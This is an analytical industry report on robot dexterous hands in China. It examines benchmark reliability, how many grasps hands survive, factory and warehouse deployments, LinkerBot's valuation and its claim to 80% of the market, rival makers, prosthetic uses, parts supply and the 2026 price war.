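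HandsOn has stricter rules than the egg example. In one task, the robot must line up blocks with a tool, and 81% of attempts ended because the hand touched the blocks directly. A benchmark that checked only the blocks' final position might have counted some of these attempts as successes.

Small trials also make success rates uncertain. Only 70 of the 113 methods in Abuelsamen's survey come with the number of trials behind a success rate. If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts, its measured success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 consecutive successes, because a robot that fails exactly 1% of the time would manage such a run only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

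Factories need rates this high because errors add up over the steps of a job. According to an industry report that Caijing cites, a robot that performs each action correctly 99% of the time gets ten in a row right only about 90% of the time.

### Factories, warehouses and shops

Most humanoids do not yet do this kind of work. Companies shipped about 22,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint cited by Caijing. Only 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, about 4,000 robots in total. More than 60% went to entertainment, education and data collection.

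Many working robots also have grippers instead of hands. For *苹果会掉、薯片会爆* (2026), reporters from the Chinese business outlet Yicai tested cleaning and shop robots from different companies. All had grippers, which dropped apples and could not handle bags of crisps. Galbot's G1 humanoid has the same difficulty in a FamilyMart shop in Beijing, although The World of Chinese reports that it can fetch drinks from the fridge and take sausages out of a warming oven.

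A crisp packet is slippery and changes shape when squeezed, and its contents break easily. A two-jaw gripper presses on two small areas, so the packet tends to slip or get crushed. Several fingers could support it from below. Galbot's difficulty gives shops a reason to want dexterous hands, but it doesn't show that such hands would manage the packet.

Results from warehouses look better. By late May 2026, the Beijing firm Robot Era had placed hundreds of robots in logistics centres, where they reportedly worked at 90% of the efficiency of human sorters. In the same month, Figure livestreamed its Figure 03 humanoid handling nearly 250,000 parcels in 200 hours, or one every 2.9 seconds. This is impressive evidence of speed and endurance, but sorting parcels mainly involves picking them up, turning them and putting them down, which requires little of the finger control needed to fasten a button.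 Policies also handled this kind of movement relatively well in HandsOn.

Geek+, which makes warehouse robots, gave its latest robot three-fingered hands as a compromise between two-finger grippers and five-fingered hands. Yicai's *人形机器人的寿命短板* (2026) quotes its head of humanoid development, Dong Qinpeng, as saying that two-finger grippers last long enough but cannot handle the millions of different products in a warehouse. Dong says a three-fingered hand has more room for larger motors and well-protected cables than a five-fingered one.

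In car manufacturing, Xiaomi has improved a robot station that places self-tapping nuts on both sides of a part. Its success rate rose from 90.2% to 98% in three months, according to Caijing. At that rate, someone would still have to deal with about ten failures in a shift of 500 operations. The figures do not show whether the job needs a hand with many joints.

Other factory robots remain slow. Caijing reports that an unnamed robot maker, when celebrating its 20,000th robot, displayed an output of 0.5 to 0.7 times a person's. At half a person's speed, a robot needs 16 hours to do the work of an eight-hour shift. That may be acceptable if it can work through the night, but its hands then have to last twice as many hours for the same output.

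In December 2025, AgiBot took its G2 robots to a tablet factory run by the electronics manufacturer Longcheer. AgiBot partner Yao Maoqing told Yicai that the team arrived confident that it would succeed easily. The factory's heavy workload and fast pace exposed dozens of problems with software, hardware and communication with other machines, which the team had to fix.

Dexterous hands are not yet widely used on production lines. The car supplier Joyson, which makes such hands, attributes this partly to a lack of stable, reliable touch data for controlling them. Zhou Chen, chief executive of the hand maker DexRobot, says in China Electronics News's *具身智能还差一“手”* (2026) that even free hands would not spread, just as a free car is no use to people without a driver. Wang (2026), in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof*, also finds that falling prices have not settled whether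 hands with several fingers can do industrial work reliably and at a competitive cost.

### How many grasps a hand survives

A warehouse robot may make 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, according to Dong, while leading makers' hands last 300,000 to 500,000 cycles. Dividing one by the other gives the time until a hand reaches its rating:

300,000 cycles ÷ 10,000 grasps a day = 30 days

500,000 cycles ÷ 8,000 grasps a day = 62.5 days

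Dong says the hands in such a warehouse are simple, with few degrees of freedom, and may break after about a month. Geek+ has an interest in this comparison because it promotes its own three-fingered design as more durable.

The calculation gives a replacement interval only if the warehouse uses the hand the way the maker tested it. One maker may count a cycle each time the fingers close on nothing, and another each time they lift a weight. Honda states that its research hand completed 450,000 cycles under various fingertip loads, but only 24,000 of them involved lifting 5 kg. A buyer who needs to lift 5 kg every time cannot assume that the hand will last 450,000 lifts.

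How long a hand lasts can depend heavily on its load. Engineers estimate that a ball bearing's life is inversely proportional to the cube of the load. If a similar part limited the life of a hand, doubling the load would cut 300,000 cycles to 37,500, which the warehouse robot would use up in four or five days. Halving the load would extend the life to 2.4 million cycles, or at least 240 days. Tendons, gears and plastic parts follow other rules, so a maker has to test the whole hand.

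Even a few heavy lifts can shorten a hand's life considerably. Suppose a hand survives 500,000 light grasps or 50,000 heavy ones, and makes 9,000 grasps a day, of which one in 20 is heavy. If the damage simply adds up, the share of its life used each day is

8,550 ÷ 500,000 + 450 ÷ 50,000 = 2.6%

The hand lasts about 38 days. With only light grasps, it would last 56.

A hand's stated lifetime also depends on how its maker defines failure. The maker may count the hand as working until a finger no longer moves, but a fingertip that has become 2 mm less accurate may already be useless for inserting plugs. A test of one hand is also a poor guide to how the next will perform. Several makers told China Electronics News that producing thousands of hands with the same performance is harder than building a single good one.

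An employee of a robot company, whom Yicai calls by the pseudonym Wang Hao, said that hands his company had bought from Inspire broke after about 50 lifts of objects weighing around 5 kg. He considered this forgivable at the price, but said an industrial hand should survive at least 10,000 uses.

An Inspire manager replied that this case was extreme and unrepresentative, and that the company's hands had lasted up to a million cycles in tests under load. Inspire has since switched some models from hard plastic to metal, because hands on working robots are exposed to strong outside forces that laboratory hands rarely meet. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Wang's company also develops its own hands. Both claims could be true if Inspire's test load was much lighter than 5 kg, or if Wang's company had a bad batch. One customer's account can't establish how long an Inspire hand normally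 lasts, but the dispute shows that a cycle count is of little use unless the load is also given.

AgiBot's maintenance manual for two of its hands, *OmniHand 灵动款 2025 灵巧手&OmniHand 专业款 2025 灵巧手 维护手册* (2026), forbids gripping objects that are too heavy, hot, sharp or rough, and warns against contact with liquids or dust without protection. The warranty lasts six months and covers only faults in materials or manufacturing. A warehouse robot would make 1.4 to 1.8 million grasps in that time, several times as many as Dong expects a hand to withstand.

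Hands with more joints and touch sensors may wear out even sooner. In 每日经济新闻's *十几万元的灵巧手寿命最多几个月* (2026), Zhang Zhengtao, chairman of the Chinese hand maker Zhongke Huisi, says they last from a few weeks to three months in continuous industrial work. His company was about to launch a hand designed for quick repair, so it stood to benefit from attention to short lifespans. A write-up on BestHub, apparently about Xiaomi's hand, supports his concern. Tendons, springs and sleeves failed before 10,000 repetitions in early trials, but after several redesigns the hand reached 150,000 cycles with consistent touch readings.

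For comparison, the Japanese firm Oriental Motor tested a simple electric gripper for 20 million grasps at maximum force. Oriental Motor's *Service Life* gives this as a reference value, not a guarantee. The table converts these and other figures into working time at 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day. It shows the scale of the differences, but the tests differ too much to rank the results.

| Device | Cycles | Test or use | Equivalent time | Source |
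| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EH4 gripper | 20 million | Maximum gripping force | 2,000–2,500 days | Oriental Motor |
| Inspire hand, company's figure | Up to 1 million | Unspecified load | 100–125 days | Yicai |
| Honda research hand | Over 450,000 | Various loads, 5% of cycles with 5 kg | 45–56 days | Honda |
| Wuji Hand | Over 300,000 | Grasps, company's figure | 30–38 days | Pei |
| Xiaomi hand | 150,000 | Unspecified load | 15–19 days | BestHub |
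| ORCA hand | 10,000 | Test ended without a failure | About 1 day | Pei |
| Inspire hand, customer's figure | About 50 | Lifting about 5 kg | Under 10 minutes | Yicai |

The ORCA figure is a minimum, because nobody knows how much longer the hand would have lasted. The hand's joints dislocate before they break, so a technician can put a finger back after a collision.

The parts behind the hand can fail first. Figure reported in November 2025 that hardware failed most often in the forearm in the robots it tested at BMW's car plant in South Carolina. The forearm packed wrist joints, electronics and moving cables into a small, hot space. Figure removed the moving cables and a circuit board from the wrist of its next robot. The robots at BMW loaded more than 90,000 metal parts, which is a long trial for a humanoid but only 9 to 11 days' work at the pace of Dong's warehouse.

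Heat also remains a problem for long shifts. According to BestHub, the motors in what is apparently Xiaomi's hand can give off more than 30 watts. A small pump circulates water through a metal channel, and half a millilitre evaporates each minute, which removes about 10 watts. The hand would use 240 millilitres of water in an eight-hour shift.

A hand that wears out quickly can still be practical if repairs are cheap and fast. Zhongke Huisi says its tendons cost almost nothing and take three minutes to replace. Replacing one every day would take up only 0.6% of an eight-hour shift, provided the technician did not also have to recalibrate the hand.

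## The companies and their strategies

Chinese hand makers' customers are also potential competitors, because a company that can build a humanoid can usually build a hand as well. Unitree and Xiaomi are already designing their own hands. LinkerBot is trying to sell hands so cheaply, and in such numbers, that robot makers have little reason to make their own. Wuji and PaXini hope to profit from data and touch sensing as well as from hands.

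### LinkerBot

LinkerBot registered in Beijing in July 2023, but its team had been working on hands since 2019, when it tried to buy miniature gearboxes abroad. Zhou Yong says in 21世纪经济报道's *史上最贵的“手”* (2026) that the gearboxes were too imprecise and expensive, so the team decided to make its own parts. In Pandaily's *The Hand That Could Change Everything*, he recalls insisting that the first mass-produced hand have 20 degrees of freedom.

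LinkerBot now sells hands ranging from six-motor models to a 42-DoF research model. KrASIA's *Linkerbot raises new funding to build a full-stack platform for robot dexterity* lists the six-motor O6 at 6,666 yuan (about $930) and the L30, which has 22 active DoF, at 99,900 yuan (about $14,000).

The company can sell hands even if humanoids do not succeed. Zhou told Reuters in May 2026 (carried by GDN Online) that many customers mount the hands on robot arms they already own. Leading industrial humanoids cost $100,000 to $150,000 each, and Zhou says two arms and a pair of hands are enough for most factory work. The company also told 付饶, for *给机器人造“手”，比造“人”更赚钱？* (2026), that one production line often needs dozens of different grippers, which makes changing products expensive. A pair of hands could replace them, though a factory would save money only if the hands lasted longer than a month or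 two.

How much the big industrial customers buy is harder to establish. In a December 2025 press release, the company called itself a "trusted dexterity partner" for Samsung and Siemens, among others. KrASIA describes both as clients, while Pandaily wrote in March 2026 only that the hands had attracted their interest. In June 2026, 21世纪经济报道 searched public sources for large commercial orders or industrial deployments and found none. Universities including Stanford, Cambridge and Tsinghua also use the hands.

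Linkerbot's sales have grown quickly. 金融界's *灵心巧手目标估值冲刺60亿美元，一家公司估值已超2030年全球灵巧手市场规模* (2026) puts its 2025 revenue at 260 million yuan (about $37 million), more than 25 times the previous year's. Zhaowei, a listed parts maker and one of the few other firms to publish such a figure, earned 23.9 million yuan from hands and their drive modules.

LinkerBot has more than 400 employees and five factories. In May it was making almost 5,000 hands a month and planned to reach 10,000 "soon". It aims to deliver 50,000 to 100,000 hands in 2026. At the May rate it would make almost 60,000 in a full year, enough to meet the lower end of that target if it can find the buyers.

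### LinkerSkillNet

Zhou told 36Kr that large technology companies will probably undercut small hand makers once they take the market seriously. His defence is LinkerSkillNet, a system that records people and robots performing manual tasks and turns the recordings into skills that customers can load onto a hand. Zhou reasons that if the skill library is big enough, a technology company will prefer to partner with LinkerBot rather than copy its hardware. LinkerBot could then charge for skills as well as hands.

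Linkerbot says its skill library had more than 500 skills by May 2026 and calls it the world's largest real-world dataset of dexterous manipulation. The Next Web's *China’s robot-hand unicorn Linkerbot is hunting a $6bn valuation* notes that nobody has independently audited the figure. The count means little without a definition of a skill, since driving a large screw and a small one could be one skill or two. The company reports nearly 100% success at driving screws and inserting USB plugs, but only in demonstrations.

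Sources disagree about the data LinkerBot uses. 21世纪经济报道 says the company insists on recordings from the physical world, while Pandaily mentions both real and simulated learning. LinkerBot has also released UMI-Dex, a recording device with the same structure as the company's robotic hand, which avoids much of the usual retargeting.

Zhou's larger plan is to put a million robots with dexterous hands to work. He predicts that they would produce more manipulation data in a day than the world collected in 2025. The arithmetic is plausible, because a million robots working eight hours a day would record 8 million hours, compared with the 500,000 usable hours that a provincial data bureau estimated China had. But customers will buy a million robots only if the robots are already useful, and Zhou is counting on the data to make them useful.

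LinkerBot may not own the data its hands record. The humanoid maker Leju, one of its investors, leads an open data project called OpenLET that uses LinkerBot hands. According to 金融界, Leju controls the collection, labelling and platform, while LinkerBot supplies only the hardware. LinkerBot also makes a wide range of hands, and a skill recorded on a hand with 22 driven joints will not simply run on one with six, so the company may have to record or adapt many skills separately for each model.

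LinkerBot also promotes different skills from the ones its customers seem to want. Zhou talks about massage, piano playing and dentistry, which he says add at least three times as much value as basic labour. A factory that fits a pair of hands to its existing robot arms is more likely to need them to drive screws and insert cables.

### The $6 billion valuation

LinkerBot raised money seven times in about a year. Its early backers included Ant Group and HongShan, formerly Sequoia's Chinese business. The company raised about 1.5 billion yuan in February 2026, and at the end of April it closed a B+ round with Fosun Capital and two state-backed investors at a $3 billion valuation.

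Days later Reuters reported that LinkerBot would seek a $6 billion valuation in its next round. The company did not say when the round would take place, or whether it would be a private investment or a stock market listing. By 9 July no new round had followed, according to RFID世界网's *传估值千亿！灵心巧手启动港交所IPO申报* (2026), although LinkerBot had begun preparing to list in Hong Kong. On 25 August, nearly four months after the first report, 金融界 still described $6 billion as a target, and no terms had been published.

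The only later price on record is lower than the April valuation. In June an existing shareholder, Xiangyuan New Material, announced that it planned to sell 0.1828% of LinkerBot for 30 million yuan:

30 million ÷ 0.001828 = 16.4 billion yuan

The sale implies a valuation of about $2.4 billion for LinkerBot, a fifth less than in April. Small stakes often sell at a discount because the buyer gets little influence and may lack the protections that investors negotiate in a new round. The sale therefore doesn't prove that LinkerBot lost value, but it doesn't support a doubling of its valuation either.

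A $6 billion valuation would be about 160 times LinkerBot's 2025 revenue. Unitree, which is profitable and sells whole robots, listed in Shanghai at about 36 times its revenue, according to 金融界's figures. Optimists compare hand makers with CATL, the battery supplier that takes a large share of the car industry's profits. They hope one hand maker could become as hard to replace, as 阿尔法工场's *头部玩家估值逼近宇树，机器人隐秘赛道的汹涌与暗流* (2026) explains. 金融界 draws the opposite lesson from the carmaker BYD, which makes its own batteries. LinkerBot would be especially exposed if robot makers similarly made their own hands, because it is the only one of China's six largest hand suppliers with no other main business.

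### The claim to 80% of the market

LinkerBot has said since at least December 2025 that it holds more than 80% of the global market for high-DoF hands, a figure that appeared that month in its *10,000 Dexterous Hands Shipped, $150 Million Raised* (2025). A brokerage repeated the figure in February 2026, and so did most later coverage. Pandaily describes it as company-disclosed. KrASIA reports that it is based on publicly disclosed data, so the market total may leave out rivals that don't disclose their shipments.

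None of these sources states how many degrees of freedom (DoF) count as high, and the claim depends on that number. The research firm GGII counted about 19,200 hands sold in China in 2025, more than 10,000 of them by Inspire. LinkerBot and BrainCo tied for second, so each sold at most about 4,600, or 24% of the total.

If "high-DoF" means 16 or 20 driven joints, Inspire's popular six-motor hand doesn't count, and both firms' figures can be correct. But if the category includes LinkerBot's O6, which has 11 joints and only six motors, it should also include Inspire's hand, which has 12 joints and six motors. In that case, even if LinkerBot had sold 10,000 qualifying hands, Inspire's 10,000 would limit LinkerBot's share to about half.

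LinkerBot's claim to over 80% of the market holds only if the market is defined narrowly, and that market is small. LinkerBot was producing more than 1,000 high-DoF hands a month, according to its press release. If that was 80% of the total, all other makers together produced about 250 a month, and one large order could have changed the shares considerably. LinkerBot still gave its share as "over 80%" in July 2026. Unitree and Xiaomi have since presented hands with 21 or 22 DoF, so that figure may well be out of date.

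Sources also disagree about who has sold 10,000 hands. LinkerBot announced its 10,000th shipment in December 2025, but 21世纪经济报道 wrote six months later that only Inspire had delivered more than 10,000. Exports and hands sold before 2025 might explain part of the difference. Counting orders as shipments might too, since 金融界 describes LinkerBot's 10,000 as cumulative orders.

LinkerBot's revenue of 260 million yuan allows a rough check of its sales. If it sold 10,000 hands, the average price was 26,000 yuan, which is reasonable for a mix of cheap and expensive models. If it sold 4,600, the average was 56,500 yuan, more than the list price of the 21-DoF L20. Unless much of the revenue came from other products, LinkerBot probably sold more hands than GGII's figures for China imply.

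### Inspire, BrainCo and the older suppliers

Inspire, founded in 2016, began by making miniature linear actuators, motors that push a rod in and out. These are the main working parts of a six-motor linkage hand, so Inspire had a head start when humanoid makers needed simple hands. Inspire supplied 98% of the hands Unitree bought from other companies in 2024 and 96% in the first nine months of 2025, according to the prospectus figures in 金融界. The figures don't show how much of Inspire's business depends on Unitree, but losing such a customer would probably hurt Inspire.

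Investors give much less weight to Inspire's lead in shipments than to LinkerBot's plans. Inspire is worth roughly $600 million by media estimates, about a tenth of LinkerBot's target valuation.

BrainCo and OYMotion both started in 2015 with brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the nervous system, and later made prosthetic hands. Prosthetic hands have to be light and compact, so making them is useful experience for building robot hands. BrainCo has since moved well beyond simple prosthetic designs with its 21-joint Revo 3.

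Other suppliers started in factory equipment. Leadshine has made motion-control products since 1997, and DH-Robotics mainly sells electric grippers. Their existing businesses can pay for hands that do not yet make a profit. DexRobot's chief executive, Zhou Chen, said in TMTPost's *DexRobot CEO Says Dexterous Hands Are Key* (2026) that the company was willing to spend 20 years or longer developing dexterous hands.

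| Company | Start | Original business | Hands sold in 2025 | Funding or valuation | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LinkerBot | 2023 | Robot hands | Tied second in China | $3 billion, April 2026 | 21世纪经济报道 |
| Inspire | 2016 | Miniature actuators | Over 10,000 | About $600 million, media estimate | 金融界 |
| BrainCo | 2015 | Brain-computer interfaces | Tied second in China | — | 21世纪经济报道 |
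| OYMotion | 2015 | Brain-computer interfaces | Next after BrainCo and LinkerBot | About 100 million yuan raised, November 2025 | DoNews |
| AGILINK | 2026 | AgiBot's hand business | — | Over $1 billion, mid-2026 | 付饶 |

### Robot makers with their own hands

Unitree commits in its prospectus to developing its robots' core parts itself, and its 22-joint Dex5-S hand shows how much less it relies on Inspire. It still leaves room for other suppliers. The two-armed humanoid it launched in April 2026 can carry several kinds of dexterous hand, according to DoNews's *灵巧手*.

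In January 2026 AgiBot spun off its hand business as AGILINK, under Xiong Kun, who had helped set up Tencent's robotics laboratory before joining AgiBot in 2025. AGILINK raised money four times in its first five months, most recently almost 1 billion yuan, from investors including Baidu. A separate company can raise its own capital and sell to other robot makers, although AgiBot's direct competitors may not want to depend on its affiliate. AgiBot also set up a company to provide robot training data, so the group can collect data, train policies and build the hands itself.

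In October 2026, AGILINK had Fu Xianghong, a master of Suzhou embroidery, train its OmniHand 3 Ultra. *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery* (Kardoudi, 2026) describes how the hand learned to split silk strands, thread a needle, stretch fabric over a frame and stitch. Silk is a demanding test of force control because fine strands break easily, but few factories need embroidery.

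AgiBot plans to list in Hong Kong at a valuation of HK$40 billion to HK$50 billion (about $5.1 billion to $6.4 billion), according to *Chinese robot maker AgiBot targets a listing in Hong Kong’s booming market* (Chan, 2026). LinkerBot, a hand company, is thus seeking about the same valuation as AgiBot, which makes whole humanoids.

Xiaomi owns the car plant where it studies the work and tests the robots, an advantage that a hand supplier cannot easily copy. If a hand fails there, Xiaomi's engineers can examine both the hand and the job. But they risk designing a hand that suits Xiaomi's production line and not much else. Robot Era, which makes the XHand1, also builds the robots that carry its hands, and it can learn from the daily use of its logistics robots.

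### Wuji and PaXini

Pan Yunzhe graduated in the United States in 2018 but started Wuji in China because parts were easier to obtain there, according to Humanoid.guide. Wuji's data glove can bring in buyers for its hand, since a laboratory that starts with the glove can then buy the hand designed to go with it. The HandsOn benchmark and the force-transfer experiments by Atar and colleagues both used Wuji's hand. Such use can lead to further sales, because a researcher who has built a simulation or policy around one hand has a reason to buy another of the same kind.

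Wuji's strategy could suffer if shared data formats and better conversion methods succeed, because its glove will then also produce good data for competitors' hands. That could increase glove sales but give customers less reason to buy Wuji's hand.

PaXini began with magnetic touch sensors and now also makes a hand and sells training data. It can profit from touch sensing even if robot makers choose another company's fingers. Touch data has no common format, which helps PaXini keep its customers, but cautious buyers may want a second supplier from the start.

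Investors are backing all these strategies. GGII counted almost 5 billion yuan of investment in Chinese hand companies in the first quarter of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. IT Juzi, another data provider, counted nearly 17 billion yuan in 2025 and over 25 billion in the first half of 2026. IT Juzi's 2025 figure is almost six times GGII's, presumably because the two count different companies as hand makers.

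### Rivals abroad

The leading American humanoid companies mostly design hands for their own robots. Tesla increased the degrees of freedom in its Optimus hand from 11 to 22. Musk had aimed to build at least 5,000 robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026, but production repeatedly fell behind schedule, and in October 2025 he blamed the hand and forearm. He promised that the third version would have a hand as dexterous as a person's. Because Tesla designs the hand and the robot together, a problem with the hand can delay the whole robot.

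Figure's parcel livestream and its trial at BMW give it the strongest public record of sustained work among these companies, but neither shows that its hands can do intricate work. Investors valued Figure at $39 billion in September 2025, 13 times LinkerBot's valuation the following April, although it ships far fewer units than Chinese firms. The Next Web suggests that American investors see humanoid companies as AI platforms, while Chinese investors see them as makers of industrial hardware.

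1X is focusing on homes with its NEO robot. A home contains more kinds of objects than a factory workstation, so the robot's hands could be useful for more tasks there but could also fail in more ways. Sanctuary AI, in Canada, has chosen hydraulic hands with very sensitive touch, which could suit work that requires both force and care.

Shadow Robot's hand remains a research instrument. Pandaily puts its price at roughly $140,000 to $280,000, and Zhou originally set out to beat it at a fraction of that price. Shadow has decades of experience and a long list of published experiments. Chinese hands with 20 driven joints now threaten its market because a laboratory can buy several for the price of one Shadow hand and accept that some will break.

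Newer companies are closer to LinkerBot's model. Proception, founded by the former Tesla Optimus engineer Jay Li, plans to sell hands to humanoid makers. Li settled a trade-secret lawsuit with Tesla and raised $11 million (Popa, 2026, *Ex-Tesla Optimus engineer settles trade secret lawsuit and raises $11M*). That is enough to develop a product, but much less than Chinese hand makers have raised.

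Sharpa, which 21世纪经济报道 counts as a foreign competitor, publishes detailed specifications of its Wave hand so that researchers can simulate it accurately. This helped get the hand chosen for Nvidia's EgoScale project. With Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Sharpa also developed a skill program that raised the success rate for rotating objects in the hand from 34% to about 90%. Sharpa gets outside researchers to develop many of the skills for its hardware, while LinkerBot is trying to build its own library of skills.

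### Hands for people

LinkerBot also wants to sell prosthetic hands for $1,000, compared with tens of thousands of dollars for some current products. Its O6 robot hand already costs less than $1,000, so the target is plausible for the mechanism, though a usable prosthesis requires much more than that.

*How Do Robotic Prosthetic Hands Work?* (Singh, 2026) describes prosthetic hands that use signals from the wearer's muscles to control their grasp. The forearm muscles that move the fingers often remain after a person loses a hand. When the wearer tenses them, electrodes on the skin pick up small voltages, and software converts these into a command such as "close" or "pinch".

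The wearer of a prosthetic hand can usually produce only a few distinct signals reliably, and sweat and small shifts of the electrodes change those signals. A hand with 20 independently driven joints is hard to use because the wearer cannot control each joint separately, so a six-motor hand with a few preset grips may work better. A prosthetic hand does not need a policy trained on thousands of hours of recordings, because the wearer can see the object, choose the grip and notice mistakes.

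Weight matters more in a prosthesis than on a robot because a prosthesis hangs from a socket around the remaining part of the arm. The O6 weighs 370 grams, about as much as a natural hand, while LinkerBot's tendon-driven L30 weighs 1.4 kg. With its centre of mass 30 cm from the elbow, the L30 would exert a torque of 1.4 × 9.8 × 0.3 = 4.1 Nm on the elbow, compared with 1.1 Nm for the O6. Many wearers also still have most of their own forearm, which leaves no room for a hand with motors in the forearm.

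The wearer also has to carry the battery, so self-locking screws are attractive. The hand should be quiet, survive rain and dishwashing, and release its grip safely if the power fails. Touch sensors can help the hand hold a paper cup, but the wearer feels nothing unless the prosthesis passes the information on, for example by vibrating against the skin.

Durability may be less of an obstacle for a prosthetic hand than for a warehouse robot's. If a person makes 1,000 grasps a day, a hand rated for 300,000 cycles would last 300 days, instead of the 30 that Geek+ fears in a warehouse. But the wearer may have to manage with one hand during a repair, while a warehouse can keep a spare.

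Finally, a specialist has to shape the socket to the wearer's arm, place the electrodes and teach the wearer to use them, and regulators may require safety tests. It is unclear whether Zhou's $1,000 includes any of this. BrainCo and OYMotion already make prosthetic hands and have experience with these steps, so LinkerBot's cheaper mechanism gives it an advantage in only part of the work of supplying a prosthesis.

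## Parts, production, prices and market figures

LinkerBot can aim for a $1,000 prosthetic hand partly because it builds hands near the factories that already supply China's car and phone makers. Pan started Wuji in China for much the same reason. *Embodied AI* (2026), a report by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that China controls 63% of the key companies in the global supply chain for humanoid parts. That estimate covers whole robots, and China's position is weaker in some of the tiny parts inside a hand.

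### What is inside a hand

According to Pei, a hand with many joints contains 16 to 20 coreless motors, each 6 to 8 mm across, and the motors account for most of its cost. In a coreless motor, the winding holds its shape without an iron core, so the rotor is light and changes speed quickly. The other main parts are gears or screws, encoders that measure joint angles, skins and force sensors, and, in tendon-driven hands, cables and sheaths.

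Hand makers increasingly develop their own motors and drives to control costs. AAC Technologies, a company best known for phone speakers, says in Gasgoo's *From Prototypes to Production* that it makes about 80% of its key components. *灵巧手持续迭代* (黄细里 and 郭雨蒙, 2025), a report for investors, lists three Chinese suppliers of miniature screws.

| Part | Leading foreign suppliers | Chinese makers | Source |
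| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coreless motors | A few European firms | AAC, Xynova | Pei, Gasgoo |
| Gears | — | Zhaowei, Xynova | Gasgoo |
| Ball and roller screws | Schaeffler, THK, NSK | Inspire, Xynova, Zhejiang Rongtai, Wuzhou Xinchun, Zhenyu | MERICS, Gasgoo, 黄细里 and 郭雨蒙 |
| Six-axis force sensors | — | AAC | Gasgoo |
| Touch sensors | — | PaXini, Daimon | Gasgoo |

Hands benefit more from suppliers' experience of making small, precise parts in large numbers than from the parts humanoids share with electric cars. Most of those shared batteries, cameras and laser scanners go into the robot's body. Zhaowei has made miniature transmissions for 25 years. Choho, which makes industrial chains, has built a hand that moves its joints with tiny sprockets and chains, and claims an efficiency of 95% to 98%. If that holds in use, it is much better than a cable that loses 27% of its tension over bends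 totalling half a turn.

Nearby suppliers also save time. *Humanoid robots in China* (Ni, 2026) quotes Jack Hallewell, co-founder of an industry website, as saying that close links between suppliers, researchers and robot companies let Chinese teams build and test prototypes far faster than is usual in the US or Europe. This is a considerable advantage because a hand often needs several redesigns before it is durable.

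### The parts that are hardest to make

Chinese coreless motors cost 30% to 40% as much as imported ones, according to Pei, but still trail them at the smallest sizes. If imported motors made up half the cost of a hand's parts, switching to Chinese ones would cut the total by 30% to 35%.

The smallest motors are difficult to make because torque scales roughly with volume. A 6 mm motor with the same proportions as an 8 mm one has only 42% of its volume, since (6 ÷ 8)³ = 0.42. That leaves little torque to lose to an uneven winding or too wide a gap between coil and magnet.

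Imports also lead in precision screws. MERICS reports that Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots need for precise positioning. It also cites a 2025 Chinese ranking that gives Japan an A for key components, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C. The same ranking places American robot hands ahead of Chinese ones, despite China's cheaper parts.

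ITES's *Dexterous Hands* (2026), from the organiser of an industrial trade fair in Shenzhen, explains why small gears are hard to produce. Engineers give the size of gear teeth as a module, the gear's diameter divided by its number of teeth. Gears in hands usually have a module of no more than 1 mm, and sometimes less than 0.3 mm. At 0.3 mm, a gear with 20 teeth is 6 mm across. If such a gear sits at a finger joint and has 0.01 mm of play between its teeth, the joint can wobble by

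0.01 mm ÷ 3 mm = 0.0033 radians, or 0.19 degrees

This moves a fingertip 9 cm away by 0.3 mm, a noticeable error when threading a needle. Heat-hardening the steel distorts the teeth further. The thinnest screws have shafts only 1.4 mm thick, which bend easily during machining, and grinding the thread inside the matching nut is even harder.

Small faults add up over a whole hand. If each of 20 joints has a 1% chance of a fault that appears only after assembly, about 18% of hands will need repair before they leave the factory (1 − 0.99²⁰). The organiser of ITES blames Tesla's repeated delays with Optimus more on inconsistent small parts than on AI. It has an interest in promoting precision machining, but Musk also blamed the hand and forearm for the delays.

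### What hands cost

The prices below come from Pei.

| Hand | Drive | Active DoF | Approximate price | Price per active DoF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LinkerBot O6 | Linkage | 6 | $930 | $155 |
| Unitree Dex5-S | Direct | 22 | $6,500 | $295 |
| Zhaowei ZWHAND | Linkage | 17–18 | $12,500 | $710 |
| Wuji Hand | Direct | 20 | $16,000 | $800 |
| Allegro V5 (South Korea) | Direct | 16 | $17,000 | $1,060 |
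| Shadow Dexterous Hand | Tendon | 20 | Over $100,000 | Over $5,000 |

The number of joints explains little of the price difference. Unitree's hand has more active joints than Shadow's and costs less than a fifteenth as much. However, Pei warns that the prices are from different dates and cover different parts and levels of support. The Shadow hand's weight, for example, includes a forearm full of motors.

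Laboratories can spend much less by building a hand themselves. Parts cost about $231 for the AmazingHand, an open-source design with eight DoF, and about $2,000 for the 16-DoF LEAP Hand. Neither figure includes labour, although a LEAP Hand takes only about four hours to assemble. Hands may be a small part of what a research setup costs. In one low-cost setup that Pei describes, two hands cost $5,000, the teleoperation equipment $7,000 and two arms $16,000.

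Touch sensors raise the price of some BrainCo hands from about 20,000 yuan (about $3,000) to 35,000 yuan, according to ITES.

MERICS cites a calculation by Guotai Securities that a humanoid priced at 160,000 yuan pays for itself in two years if it replaces a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year. Chinese industrial humanoids cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average. Chen, of Zhaowei, told Gasgoo that hands will eventually make up 10% to 15% of a robot's hardware cost. At that share, a pair of hands for a 160,000-yuan robot could cost at most 16,000 to 24,000 yuan, but two hands at 20,000 yuan each cost 40,000. If a busy warehouse robot wore out a pair every two months, replacements at that price would cost 240,000 yuan a year, three times the cost of the worker.

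### The price war of 2026

Chinese hands that once cost 50,000 or 100,000 yuan now compete with hands that cost around 20,000 yuan, according to ITES. The Bamboo Works' *A deep dive into China's humanoid robot industry* puts the price of Inspire's latest five-finger hand at 18,000 yuan, half that of similar products a year earlier. *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half* (Liao, 2026) also reports that hand costs have halved, but notes that precision parts have not followed the trend.

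Bamboo Works attributes Inspire's lower price mainly to rising shipments, while Liao emphasises competition. A maker can cut its price and keep its margin if larger volumes make each hand cheaper to build, but cutting the price only to match a rival shrinks the margin, especially when motors and screws stay expensive. For example, if a maker halved the price of a 40,000-yuan hand containing 20,000 yuan of parts, it would earn nothing on the hand unless the parts also became cheaper.

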